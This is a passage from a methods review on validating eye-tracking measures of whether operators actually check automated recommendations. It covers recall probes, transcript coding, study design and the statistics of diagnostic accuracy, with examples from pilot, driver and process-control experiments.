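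Russo and colleagues' addition task illustrates how reconstruction works. Students made an average of 10.1 statements per problem when thinking aloud, 7.6 when reporting afterwards with only their answer in view, and 13.3 when reporting afterwards with the original numbers in view. Anyone who knows how to add can describe the steps from the numbers alone, and a trained operator can do much the same with a diagnosis and a set of readings.

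### Pilots who remembered evidence that was not there

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which professional pilots flew a simulator with a modern computerised cockpit. During one event, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. The other indicators showed no sign of fire, so a pilot who checked them had reason to doubt the message.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots who shut the engine down later said several indicators had confirmed the fire, though these indicators had not been present. The researchers called this phantom memory and found it again in an experiment published in 2001. Mosier does not say how many pilots did this, so her account can't show how common it is.

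The name suggests that the error arose when the pilots recalled the event. Mosier instead describes a tendency among experienced pilots to see what they expect rather than what is there, which would mean that at least part of the error occurred in the cockpit. The pilots' reports can't show when the error arose, because a pilot who misread an indicator and one who later imagined it would give the same account.

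For a study of verification, the direction of the memory error matters more than its cause. The pilots remembered a check that supported what they had done. If people who follow a wrong recommendation tend to remember confirming evidence, their reports will overstate checking in the cases where it failed. This can happen even when they aren't lying or trying to please the researcher, so telling them to be honest won't solve the problem.

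An eye tracker might not expose a phantom memory either, because a pilot could glance at an unlit fire light and later remember it as lit. A researcher would have to compare the remembered state of the light with the log of the cockpit display to find the error. The three AutoCAMS participants who remembered a standard nitrogen flow made a similar mistake, which the researchers could detect because they had asked about the reading itself.

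Still, pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they dealt with the automation also checked it more often and made fewer errors. When the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, it made no significant difference to performance. A self-report can thus help distinguish groups of people even if it is a poor record of what one person saw during one event.

### Collecting the reports

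Researchers validating gaze measures should collect the most independent evidence first. They should stop the simulation as soon as the participant has responded to the planted error, and ask any recall questions before the participant can reconstruct the event. Nobody should reveal until the end that the recommendation was wrong.

The participant then describes what they were thinking between the alarm and the decision, without any recording. Suitable prompts are "Please go on" and "What happened next?" Questions such as "Did you check the flow?" or "Why did you look there?" suggest an answer or ask for a justification. This stage has to come soon after the event. When Prokop and colleagues waited until the end of a 20- to 40-minute game, their two pilot participants could describe only their general strategies.

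Next, the participant watches a recording of the screen without the gaze marker. The researcher should blur the raw data in it so that the participant cannot read out the values. In the last stage, participants watch another replay, half with the marker and half without it. The group without the marker shows how much people add just because they are watching again, and the difference between the groups shows how much the marker contributes.

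Some participants should go through the same stages after a correct recommendation. Their reports show how people describe an ordinary check, and including them keeps coders from assuming that every transcript involves an error.

### Coding what people say

Coders then classify what each participant said about each necessary reading.

| Code | Rule |
|---|---|
| Looked | Mentions looking at the reading or its page, but not what it showed |
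| Read the value | Says what the reading showed |
| Compared | Relates the reading to what the recommendation implies |
| Dismissed | Says that the reading conflicted with the recommendation, and that they accepted the recommendation anyway |

The first code adds nothing to a gaze record. "Read the value" is evidence of awareness if the value is correct. The other two codes are evidence of processing, because the participant must have used the reading to judge the recommendation. A statement about habits, such as "I always check the flow", gets no code because it isn't about this check.

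The coders shouldn't see the gaze data or know whether the participant caught the error. If they knew that someone had looked at the flow for three seconds, they might interpret a vague remark as a comparison. Someone else should remove statements about the final decision from the transcripts where possible. The blinding can't be complete, because coders can infer that a participant who dismissed a conflict accepted the recommendation. After the coding, a different person compares the reported values with the display log.

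Suppose the operator at the chemical plant looked at the flow for half a second and then accepted the false diagnosis of a leak. The flow was 41 litres a minute, which is normal. An invented transcript might include these statements.

| Stage | Statement | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | "It came up as a leak. I always check the flow." | None |
| No recording | "So I went to the flow page, and it all looked right." | Looked |
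| Replay without marker | "The flow was about forty there." | Read the value |
| Replay with marker | "I'm on the flow because a leak would have brought it down." | Compared |
| Replay with marker | "But that meter has stuck before, so I went with the computer." | Dismissed |

Although the transcript as a whole suggests that the operator noticed the conflict and dismissed it, the operator made both statements about the conflict after seeing the marker on the flow reading. The operator had also said earlier that everything looked right, which a person who had noticed a conflict would be unlikely to say.

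Before the marker appeared, the strongest code was "read the value". The value was accurate and could not have been read from the blurred recording, though an operator who knows the usual flow might have guessed it. The researcher should use this earlier code when testing gaze and report the later one separately. Otherwise, a comparison that the gaze replay may have prompted would count as evidence for the gaze measure.

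At least two people should code the transcripts independently so that the researcher can measure their agreement. Percentage agreement is misleading when one code is very common, because coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

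Suppose both coders use "looked" for 60% of cases, "read the value" for 20%, and "compared" and "dismissed" for 10% each. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 42%. If they actually agree on 80% of cases, kappa is 0.66. The researcher should also calculate kappa with "compared" and "dismissed" merged into one group and the other two codes into another. Coders may agree on nearly every plain mention of looking but disagree about which participants noticed a conflict, and the test of gaze depends on that second judgement.

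## Combining the measures to find where a check failed

An operator at the chemical plant who looks at the flow reading and then closes the valve may not have taken in the number, may not have known that a leak would lower it, or may have seen that the reading contradicted the computer but trusted the computer anyway. The gaze data and control log are the same in all three cases. Asking for the flow value should identify an operator who missed it, and asking how a leak affects the flow should identify one who didn't know. An operator who trusted the computer may be able to explain why.

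These operators need different help. Displaying the number in larger type might help someone who missed it, but it would not help someone who read it without knowing what it meant.

### Five patterns

In the table below, the computer has wrongly diagnosed a leak and the flow is normal. The patterns follow the chain from exposure to action, and each has another possible explanation because each measure can fail.

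| Pattern | Evidence | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looked | No fixation on the flow; accepts the leak | Did not check | The tracker lost the eyes, or the operator relied on an earlier look |
| Looked and not recalled | Fixates the flow; accepts the leak; can't give the value | Did not take in the reading | Took it in and forgot it, or now remembers a value that fits the diagnosis |
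| Recalled and not understood | Fixates the flow; accepts the leak; gives the value; can't say what a leak would do to it | Did not know that the reading ruled out a leak | Guessed the usual value without taking in the reading |
| Understood and discounted | Fixates the flow; accepts the leak; gives the value; knows that a leak would lower it | Saw the conflict and trusted the computer | Made the connection only when the researcher asked |
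| Detected without a recorded fixation | No fixation on the flow; rejects the leak | Saw the reading in peripheral vision, or the tracker missed the look | Distrusted the computer, or guessed |

Some of the rival explanations are easy to test. If the tracker lost the operator's eyes while the flow page was open, the researcher should classify that trial as unknown, because missing gaze data is not evidence that the operator did not look. An operator who made the connection only when asked will probably not have mentioned a conflict beforehand, and will have been confident in the decision.

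Forgetting is harder to rule out. Operators who look at the flow, reject the leak and still can't give the value are a rough guide to how common it is, since most of them presumably used the reading and then forgot it. If they are rare, forgetting is less likely to explain why operators who accepted the leak can't give the value. This comparison may understate forgetting, though, because a reading is easier to remember when you notice that it contradicts the diagnosis.

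Detection without a recorded fixation can be common. *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, by Mumaw, Billman and Feary, describes a 2006 study by Björklund and others in which six airline crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. Company policy was to look at each change of autopilot mode on the display and then call it out. Pilots made 146 callouts, 114 of them before fixating the mode labels. Lost tracking may explain some of these, because gaze data were missing for 103 of the 521 mode changes.

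The pilots may have seen the labels change in their peripheral vision, or they may have announced what they expected to see. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots generally have a strong expectation of what a display will show. A pilot who has just selected a mode can announce it without getting any information from the display, and will be right whenever the automation behaves normally. A planted error can distinguish between these explanations. If the display shows an unexpected mode, a pilot who names that mode must have seen it, while one who names the expected mode was probably not reporting what was there.

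### Mode labels in a Boeing 747

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens combined behaviour, gaze and knowledge questions in their 2007 cockpit experiment. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up: ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers drew separate areas of interest round the labels for the pitch, roll and autothrottle modes.

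In the event described earlier, the autopilot was in VNAV ALT mode during the cruise and had to be in VNAV PTH to descend on schedule. Four of the 20 pilots got it into the right mode, and nine fixated the label showing the wrong mode but did nothing. Mumaw and colleagues report that the remaining seven either did not fixate the label or had no usable gaze data for that period, so we can't assume that all seven failed to look.

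Many pilots showed surprise, so deliberate discounting is unlikely for most of the nine. A recall probe during the cruise might have separated those who missed the label from those who read it without understanding it, but the published accounts of this event don't mention one.

After the flight, the researchers asked pilots how each mode behaves, and the answers show whether a pilot knew enough to act on the label. A pilot who doesn't know that VNAV ALT keeps the aircraft level has no reason to act, however carefully they read the label. If the pilot can explain the mode, they more likely failed to take in the label or to connect it with the coming descent.

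Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that both kinds of failure occurred. Pilots often failed to verify the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. In other cases they did not process the labels deeply enough to see what they implied, and gaps in their understanding of complex modes contributed. Such gaps were already plausible, because before analysing the data Mumaw had listed the automation's control of the vertical path among the things that pilots understood poorly. As for attention, Mumaw and colleagues report that pilots did not fixate 31% to 40% of mode changes within 20 seconds, depending on the type of change.

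The knowledge questions can't establish where an individual pilot's check failed, though. A pilot who doesn't understand VNAV ALT may also have failed to take in the label. And because the test came after the flight, some pilots may have learned what the mode does by watching the aircraft fail to descend. They would then pass the test, and their earlier lack of understanding would be mistaken for inattention.

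The researchers also displayed a mode label that was wrong for the phase of flight three times, for several minutes each. Pilots fixated the false labels in 31 cases but said one was wrong only once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that pilots either did not notice the label or did not understand the modes well enough to object. A pilot could also have noticed an odd label and waited to see whether it mattered. Freezing the simulator and asking pilots which mode was showing would have tested whether they had noticed the label, and then asking whether that mode was appropriate would have tested whether they understood it.

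### Drivers who expected the car to act

The test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* show a different kind of misunderstanding. In them, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on an obstacle. Of the 16 who had read a short manual telling them to supervise the car, 5 crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who had taken a half-hour class warning them that the system did not detect objects on the road. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not.

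Afterwards, many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8.

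"Understood and discounted" comes closest to describing these drivers but doesn't quite fit. Most of them could presumably have said that something was in the road and that somebody had to avoid it, but they were wrong about what the car would do. Asking them only about the obstacle would not have revealed this mistake. A written test of the car's limitations might not have revealed it either, because drivers can remember a warning from a class and still not apply it on the road.

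An operator can make the same mistake with a diagnosis. They may read the normal flow, know that a leak would lower it, and assume the computer aid has already taken the flow into account. Knowledge questions should therefore cover the aid as well as the plant, including which readings the aid uses and what it can't detect.

The crashes also involved an earlier failure. The obstacle was briefly visible about 14 seconds before the driver would reach it, and then the car in front hid it until about 3 seconds before. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not perceived it until the car in front moved away, and another was unsure. All 11 had been looking towards it when it was first visible. Their response to that first view matches "looked and not recalled", although the researchers coded only whether drivers' eyes were on the road ahead, so some may never have fixated the obstacle.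 A single crash can therefore combine two patterns, so researchers need to apply the table separately to each opportunity to notice the problem.

Looking away was still a risk, even though drivers can also crash with their eyes on an obstacle. Among the 60 drivers who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

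The interviews are also open to another explanation, because trust in the car is an obvious reason to give after a crash for having done nothing. Participants may have been trusting the experimenters as well as the car, since they all worked for Volvo Cars, a safety driver was on board, and some said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

A researcher should not infer awareness from a fast, practised response alone, even if the response is correct. In another of the experiments, 30 drivers rode in a car that braked for the obstacle by itself. Six steered away, and two of the six were unaware that they had done so. This is less likely to happen when an operator has to choose a repair from a menu.

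### How one measure changes another

Researchers who collect all this evidence from the same person have to order the measures so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. The table lists the main risks.

| Measure | What it can change | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Participants may look at the raw data more because they know about the tracker | Explain the tracker without mentioning checks |
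| Knowledge questions | Participants learn which readings matter, then look at them more and catch more errors | Cover every fault during training, and ask about the planted fault only after the recall questions |
| Recall probe during the task | Participants expect more questions and memorise values | Ask nothing until the planted error |
| Planted error that a participant notices | Later checks become more careful | Analyse the first error separately |
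| Recall questions after the decision | The participant's account may include readings only because the questions named them | Ask about several readings, and have some participants give their account first |
| Free account of the check | Participants may settle on a story and recall values that fit it | Ask the recall questions first |
| Gaze replay | Participants describe looks that they don't remember | Leave it until last |

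Researchers seem to have measured few of these effects in verification tasks, so a pilot study should check the ones that matter most. Mumaw and Billman recommend building questions into the job where possible. For example, a colleague in the control room might ordinarily ask for the flow. Such a question is less conspicuous, but it still draws attention to the reading, so it should not come before the check under study.

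When to question the operator depends on what the researcher wants to know. Periodic questions like Casner and Schooler's can show how attention varies over a flight, but in a study of a single check they would remind the operator to concentrate.

Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, instead questioned participants only at the end. The participants wore an eye tracker while they drove a simulated car in manual and partially automated modes, then took a surprise test on which roadside billboards they had passed. The test could not affect where they had looked, but the delay gave them more time to forget.

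### One session from start to finish

The session begins with training on every fault that the aid can diagnose, followed by a test. The test covers all the faults and what the aid can and can't do, so it doesn't single out the fault that the researcher will plant. The researcher should describe the study to participants truthfully but in general terms. For example, Zaal and colleagues told pilots that the study investigated how pilots' activities contribute to safety, and did not mention monitoring.

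The researcher then calibrates the tracker for each participant and presents a series of correct recommendations. Participants report their confidence as part of each decision, for example by choosing between "close valve, certain" and "close valve, unsure". This takes almost no time, and the options never change, so participants can't tell from them that one recommendation is wrong. An observer notes any comments and when the participant made them, as the observer did in Zaal and colleagues' scenarios.

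The planted error appears only once. As soon as the participant commits to a decision, the simulation stops and the screens go blank, before the valve has any effect. If the plant kept running, the participant might work out from the consequences that the diagnosis was wrong, as some of the 747 pilots may have done when their aircraft stayed level. The simulation should also stop this way for participants who reject the leak diagnosis. If a participant has not decided by a preset deadline, the researcher stops the simulation and records that no decision was made.

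The researcher first asks "What was the flow?" and then asks about two or three other readings. The participant must have read one of these for another task, so their answer gives some indication of how much they have forgotten. The researcher doesn't say whether the answers are right. The participant then describes the check in their own words, without a recording.

The researcher then asks what the flow would be if there were a leak, and whether the participant thought the computer had taken the flow into account. These questions come late because they point directly to the contradiction. If the participant fails the leak question here but passed it in training, they may have forgotten the answer or been unable to apply it under pressure. A participant who failed it in training but passes now probably learned something during the session.

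The replays come next, with the gaze marker shown last. Finally, the researcher reveals the planted error, asks whether the participant had suspected one or heard about it from someone else, and asks them not to tell colleagues. This request matters when all the participants work for the same company, and researchers in the driving experiments made a similar one.

### When two measures can't share a trial

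Recall and error detection have to be measured at different points in a session. It is best to ask what an operator took in immediately after their eyes leave the flow reading, but stopping then prevents them from making a decision. Only the first planted error catches people unprepared, so one person can't supply both results. The researcher can instead randomly assign some participants to a session that stops for the recall question and others to one that continues until they make a decision.

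| When the session stops | First question | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| At the decision, after a wrong diagnosis | The flow value | How gaze, detection and recall fit together in the same person |
| When the eyes first leave the flow reading, after a wrong diagnosis | The flow value | How many people took in the reading before deciding |
| At the decision, after a correct diagnosis | The flow value | How well people recall readings after an ordinary check |
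| At the decision, after a wrong diagnosis | "What happened?" | Whether recall questions change people's accounts |
| After the consequences appear, following a wrong diagnosis | None; an observer records the reaction | Whether people who accepted the diagnosis are surprised |

In a hypothetical study, 50 participants fixate the flow reading, and the simulation stops as their eyes leave it. Forty (80%) then give the exact value, which would be hard to guess. Another 50 fixate the reading and continue to a decision, and 30 (60%) reject the leak diagnosis. Because the participants who were stopped were chosen at random, about 80% of those who continued should also have taken in the value. Even if everyone who rejected the diagnosis did so because of the flow, about 20% must have taken in the value and still accepted the diagnosis. They may have failed to understand it, forgotten it or discounted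 it.

This comparison gives a share of the group and can't show which individuals took in the reading. It is also imprecise with these numbers, because the 20-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38 points. A narrower estimate would require many more participants.

When surprise doesn't matter, such as in a comparison of recall and think-aloud after correct recommendations, repeated trials require fewer participants. Each participant can do some trials with each method, as long as the order varies between participants. Zaal and colleagues used this approach to study the flight director, a cockpit display that shows pilots how to steer. Each pilot flew two scenarios with it on and two with it off, in one of four orders. The researchers had planned for six pilots in each order but could recruit only 19, which left five in three of the orders and four in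 the other. Repeated recall and think-aloud trials should come after the first planted error, or involve different participants, because after a single recall question participants know that more may follow.

A small study won't have enough participants for all five versions of the session. The version with a wrong diagnosis that stops at the decision should take priority, because it is the only one that lets researchers compare gaze with both detection and recall in the same people. The version with a correct diagnosis should come next, as a baseline for recall.

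## Calculating how well looking predicts processing

The researcher can sort participants into four groups by whether they looked and whether they met the criterion. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road driving study, did this for drivers' reactions to the brake light of the car ahead. Drivers counted as having looked if they fixated the light for at least 100 milliseconds, and as having responded if they reported it aloud. The study classed drivers who looked but did not respond as inattentionally blind, and those who responded without looking as having detected the light in the area around their point of gaze.

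For verification, the four groups are these.

| | Processed the data | Did not process the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete check | *a* | *b* |
| Incomplete check | *c* | *d* |

Among people who processed the data, sensitivity is the share whom the measure classifies as having made a complete check, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Among people who did not process the data, specificity is the share whom it classifies as having made an incomplete check, *d* / (*b* + *d*). People who looked but failed to see are in group *b*, so they lower specificity.

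A supervisor reading a gaze record has a different question, because they know that the operator looked and want to know whether the operator processed the data. The positive predictive value, *a* / (*a* + *b*), answers it. If *p* is the share of people who process the data, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Altman and Bland's *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994) shows how much this depends on *p*, using a liver scan with a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628. When 75% of patients had an abnormal liver, 88% of the abnormal scans were correct. If only 25% had one, 45% would be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity. In a study of verification, *p* depends on training, how obvious the contradiction is and how much people trust the aid.

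### The AutoCAMS counts

Manzey and colleagues report how many participants caught the wrong diagnosis, which can serve as the criterion. But they report whether the check was complete only for participants who followed the diagnosis, so *b* and *d* are known individually but *a* and *c* only as a total. Assuming that everyone who caught the error had made a complete check gives an upper bound on the predictive value, because moving anyone from *a* to *c* would lower it.

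The earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues allows the same calculation. Of its 23 participants, 74% followed a wrong diagnosis, and 80% of those had made an incomplete check.

| | Earlier experiment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with an aid | 23 | 42 | 88 |
| Caught the error | 26% | 24 (57%) | 77 (88%) |
| Errors exposed by an incomplete check (specificity) | 80% | 7 of 18 (39%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
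| Complete checks followed by detection (predictive value), at most | 64% | 24 of 35 (69%) | 77 of 82 (94%) |

In Experiment 2, 94% of the participants who made a complete check had caught the error. That is only slightly higher than the 88% of all participants who caught it, so a complete check adds little evidence of processing. The click log identified only 6 of the 11 participants who missed the error. The earlier experiment has the highest specificity of the three but the lowest predictive value, because three-quarters of its participants followed the wrong diagnosis.

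The formula can separate the quality of the measure from how often participants caught the error. With Experiment 1's specificity of 39% and Experiment 2's detection rate of 88%, the predictive value would be 92%. So about 23 of the 25 percentage points between the two experiments' predictive values come from Experiment 2's higher detection rate.

A fairer single figure is the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). The odds of detection before anyone looks at the log, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds once the log shows a complete check. In Experiment 1 the initial odds were 24 to 18, or 1.33, and the ratio was at most 1.6, so a complete check raised the odds to at most 2.2. The likelihood ratio was at most 2.2 in Experiment 2 and about 5 in the earlier experiment.

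These upper bounds may also be well above the true values, because a participant can reject a diagnosis after opening a single contradictory reading. If only 15 of the 24 people who caught the error in Experiment 1 had made a complete check, the predictive value would be 15 in 26, or 58%. That is almost the same as the overall detection rate, so a supervisor would learn almost nothing from seeing a complete check. The results don't rule this out, since people who caught the error and people who followed it did not differ reliably in the share of necessary readings they opened.

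### Testing the difference in recall

In Experiment 2, recall failed for 4 of the 5 participants who followed the error after a complete check and for 4 of the 77 who caught it, or 8 of 82 in all. Fisher's exact test suits such small groups because it counts possibilities directly. There are 27,285,336 ways to choose 5 people from 82, and 5,236 of them include at least 4 of the 8 whose recall failed. If recall failure were unrelated to following the error, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 experiments (*p* ≈ 0.0002).

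The result would hold even if one or two of the four failures had really been successes: *p* would be 0.004 with one such scoring mistake and 0.04 with two. It is reasonable to conclude that failed recall and following the error are associated.

But five people are too few to show how strongly failed recall is associated with such errors. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 5 is 28% to 99%, so failed recall could accompany anything from a minority of these errors to nearly all of them.

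### How many participants a study needs

The most important cases for validating gaze measures are people who make a complete check and still follow the error, but these cases are scarce. They made up 11 of the 42 aided participants in Experiment 1 and 5 of the 88 in Experiment 2. At those rates, a researcher would need about 115 and about 530 participants, respectively, to collect 30 such cases. The rates differ partly because half the participants in Experiment 2 had already seen the aid fail.

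Even 30 cases would give only a rough estimate. If half of them failed a recall probe, the margin of error on that failure rate would be about 18 percentage points either way. A study with 115 or 530 participants would also reach 30 cases only on average, with a roughly even chance of falling short. For an 80% chance of at least 30 cases, it would need about 130 or 600 participants, plus replacements for those whose eyes the tracker loses.

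A harder planted error would produce more cases per participant, but more of those cases would come from people who could not have diagnosed the fault even without the aid.

### Several trials from each person

Repeating the test gives more data from the same people, but the contradictions become less surprising. Each extra trial also adds less information than a trial with a new person would, because a person who misses one contradiction is more likely to miss the next. Suppose 40 people each complete 20 trials, and the correlation between two trials by the same person is 0.2. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with independent trials, so the 800 trials carry about as much information as 167 people tested once.

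*Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) describes three ways to allow for clustering in medical tests. A researcher can enlarge the variance, as in the example, or use one of two kinds of regression. A generalised estimating equation describes the population average. A mixed model gives each person their own baseline and describes how the odds change for a given individual. *The diagnostic accuracy of urine-based tests for bladder cancer varies greatly* used both regressions on the same patients and notes that their results are interpreted differently.

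The odds ratio for an individual operator can differ from the odds ratio for a group. If a complete check raises a careful operator's chance of catching an error from 80% to 95%, and a careless operator's from 10% to 35%, the odds rise nearly fivefold for each of them. But their average chance rises from 45% to 65%, which increases the odds by a factor of only 2.3. The group ratio suits a decision about a display that many people will use, while a claim about what a check does for a particular operator should be based on the individual ratio.

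A mixed model can also separate two relationships that a single correlation combines, and that differed in strength in the experiment with six dials. A suitable model for dwell is:

log odds of detection = constant + *B* × (person's average dwell) + *W* × (dwell on this trial − person's average dwell) + person's baseline + difficulty of this error

*B* shows whether people who generally look longer catch more errors. *W* shows whether a person is more likely to catch an error on trials where they look longer than usual, which is more relevant to judging a single check.

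The last term matters because planted errors differ. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) fitted a mixed model to people's judgements of whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. The tasks differed substantially, and baseline accuracy was higher on those that contained errors. If one planted error is easy to spot and appears in a large graph that people look at for a long time, an analysis that ignores such differences will wrongly attribute its high detection rate to dwell.

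### Choosing a dwell threshold

Researchers have to decide how long a look must last to count as a check. The minimum was 100 milliseconds in the brake-light study, 60 in the motorcycle study described earlier, and 200 in the reanalysis of the nursing students. A short minimum includes nearly everyone who processed the reading, along with many who did not. Raising it excludes more of those who did not, but also people who read quickly.

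A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who processed the reading dwelt on it longer than a randomly chosen person who did not process it. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) started from the rule that drivers are aware of an object if their gaze stays within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. Varying the minimum time from 10 milliseconds to 3 seconds gave an area of about 0.71, and so did varying the distance. Dwell predicted awareness better than guessing, but no minimum duration would have made it accurate.

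If researchers try many thresholds and report the one that works best, the reported accuracy will be too high. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect with real scores from 44,503 people. They treated them as the whole population, in which the best cutoff was 8 points, and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In each sample, they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

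In samples of 100, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and sensitivity came out 6.4 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, it was still 1.8 points too high. Fixing the cutoff at 8 beforehand kept the average error under one point at every sample size.

The overestimate affected sensitivity because only about 10% of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained only about ten cases for choosing the cutoff. In most studies of verification, the smaller group is the people who missed the error, so specificity is the figure likely to be overestimated. Levis and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from cutoffs that differ between studies, since the best cutoff varied widely between their samples even though all came from the same population. If the best cutoff is 300 milliseconds in a study of pilots and 500 in a study of nurses, the two professions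 may not differ at all.

Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the threshold from earlier work, or by choosing it on one group of participants and testing it on another. If there are too few participants to divide, they can leave out one person at a time, choose the threshold on the rest and test it on the person left out. All of a person's trials have to stay in the same group. Otherwise the threshold may fit that person's habits and appear to work on new data when it would fail on a new person. Researchers should publish the results for every threshold they tried.

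Researchers may also be tempted to choose whichever gaze measure gives a significant result. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tested whether a range of eye-movement measures differed with the source of the information. Three had *p*-values between 0.033 and 0.044, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but correcting for the number of tests raised them to between 0.069 and 0.086.

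### When the criterion is unreliable

The calculations so far assume that the criterion is always correct. Suppose instead that 80 of 100 people process a reading, that a gaze measure classifies all 100 correctly, and that the researcher tests the measure against a recall probe. Twelve of the 80 have forgotten the value, and 2 of the other 20 guess it. Of the 30 people who fail the probe, only 18 have a gaze record that shows no check, so a perfect gaze measure appears to have a specificity of 60%. Its apparent sensitivity is 97% (68 out of 70). Specificity suffers more because most people processed the reading, so even a modest rate of forgetting adds many of them to the small group who fail the probe.

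One participant in Experiment 2 followed the wrong diagnosis but correctly reported all the evidence against it. Judging the measure by processing rather than by the decision makes this person's complete check count for the measure instead of against it, and raises specificity from 6 in 11 to 6 in 10.

With scores instead of categories, random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

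observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance. In the dial experiment, the recall scores had a standard deviation of 8.6, and chance alone would produce one of 7.6. Squaring both figures shows that chance accounts for about 78% of the variance, which leaves a reliability of about 0.22. Correcting for error in the recall scores alone would raise the correlation between recall and detection from 0.20 to about 0.43. This correction is rough because the reliability is itself an estimate, so a researcher should report the corrected correlation beside the observed one.

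Processing can also be estimated from several imperfect tests, without being observed directly. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* sets out the method for infections. Applied to gaze, detection and recall, the method has seven unknowns, which are the share of people who processed the data and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results. Because the shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, only seven can vary independently, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

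In its simplest form, the model assumes that the three tests make their mistakes independently. Among people who processed the reading, those who caught the error would have to be no more likely to recall the value than those who missed it. That is doubtful, because noticing a contradiction makes a value more memorable and also lengthens dwell time. Such shared influences can make all the measures look better than they are, whereas random error makes them look worse. Three tests provide too little information to check the independence assumption, so the method is better for showing how much the conclusions could change than for settling them.

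### Averages and individuals

In Experiment 1, participants opened a high share of the necessary readings on average while the aid was right, but this average did not indicate that 18 of the 42 would follow the aid when it was wrong.

A difference between averages can also mislead. In the longer sessions of Experiment 2, participants who had met an early failure later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other participants, a statistically reliable difference. Yet 2 of the 22 people in the early-failure group followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 22 in the other group. With so few errors, the groups may have differed in risk, but we can't tell from the averages.

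Bahner and colleagues found a much larger gap. During the first nine faults, people who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. The overall average was 60%, which is not a good estimate for either group.

In Experiment 1, time per reading differed between people who caught the error and people who followed it (*p* < 0.01). If the times were normally distributed with equal spread, the published test statistic implies an area under the curve of roughly 0.78. This means that if we randomly paired someone who caught the error with someone who followed it, the person who followed it would have spent longer on each reading in about one pair in five. A supervisor who used time per reading to decide which operators had checked properly would make many mistakes.

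### Judging a published claim

*How to read a paper*, a guide to judging studies of medical tests, reports that only 27% of published studies explicitly defined the range of people they tested. It recommends including patients with different but commonly confused conditions. The equivalent in a gaze study is a planted error that resembles the true fault closely enough for a careless check to miss it. Someone reading a claim that gaze measures verification can ask:

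- Does the paper give all four counts, or enough to work them out?
- What share of people caught the error, and how much better than that share does gaze predict?
- How many people made a complete check and still failed?
- Did everyone face the criterion, or only people with a certain gaze record or decision?
- Did the researchers fix the threshold, area of interest and time window in advance, or test them on new people?
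- How many gaze measures did they try, and did they correct for the number?
- If people contributed several trials, did the analysis allow for it?
- How reliable is the criterion, and could one mistake affect both it and the gaze measure?
- Does the evidence concern individual checks, or only averages over groups?

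## Gaze features that separate processed from unprocessed looks

Dwell time is only a small part of what an eye tracker records. The tracker also records the size of each saccade (a jump of the eyes from one fixation to the next), how soon the person first looks after an event, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light. An operator might look at a flow reading for half a second and take it in, then later stare at it blankly for the same time. Dwell time would not distinguish the two looks, but one of the other measures might.

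### Missed warnings in an air traffic task

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, looked for gaze differences between processed and unprocessed looks in a simplified air traffic control task. Twenty-six postgraduate students watched a 50-minute recording of a radar screen and counted the aircraft that entered, took off and landed. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time in another part of the screen, for ten seconds each, and the students had to record which of eight types each warning was. Before the task, they had 40 minutes of training and then had to answer all 25 questions correctly in a test on the warnings.

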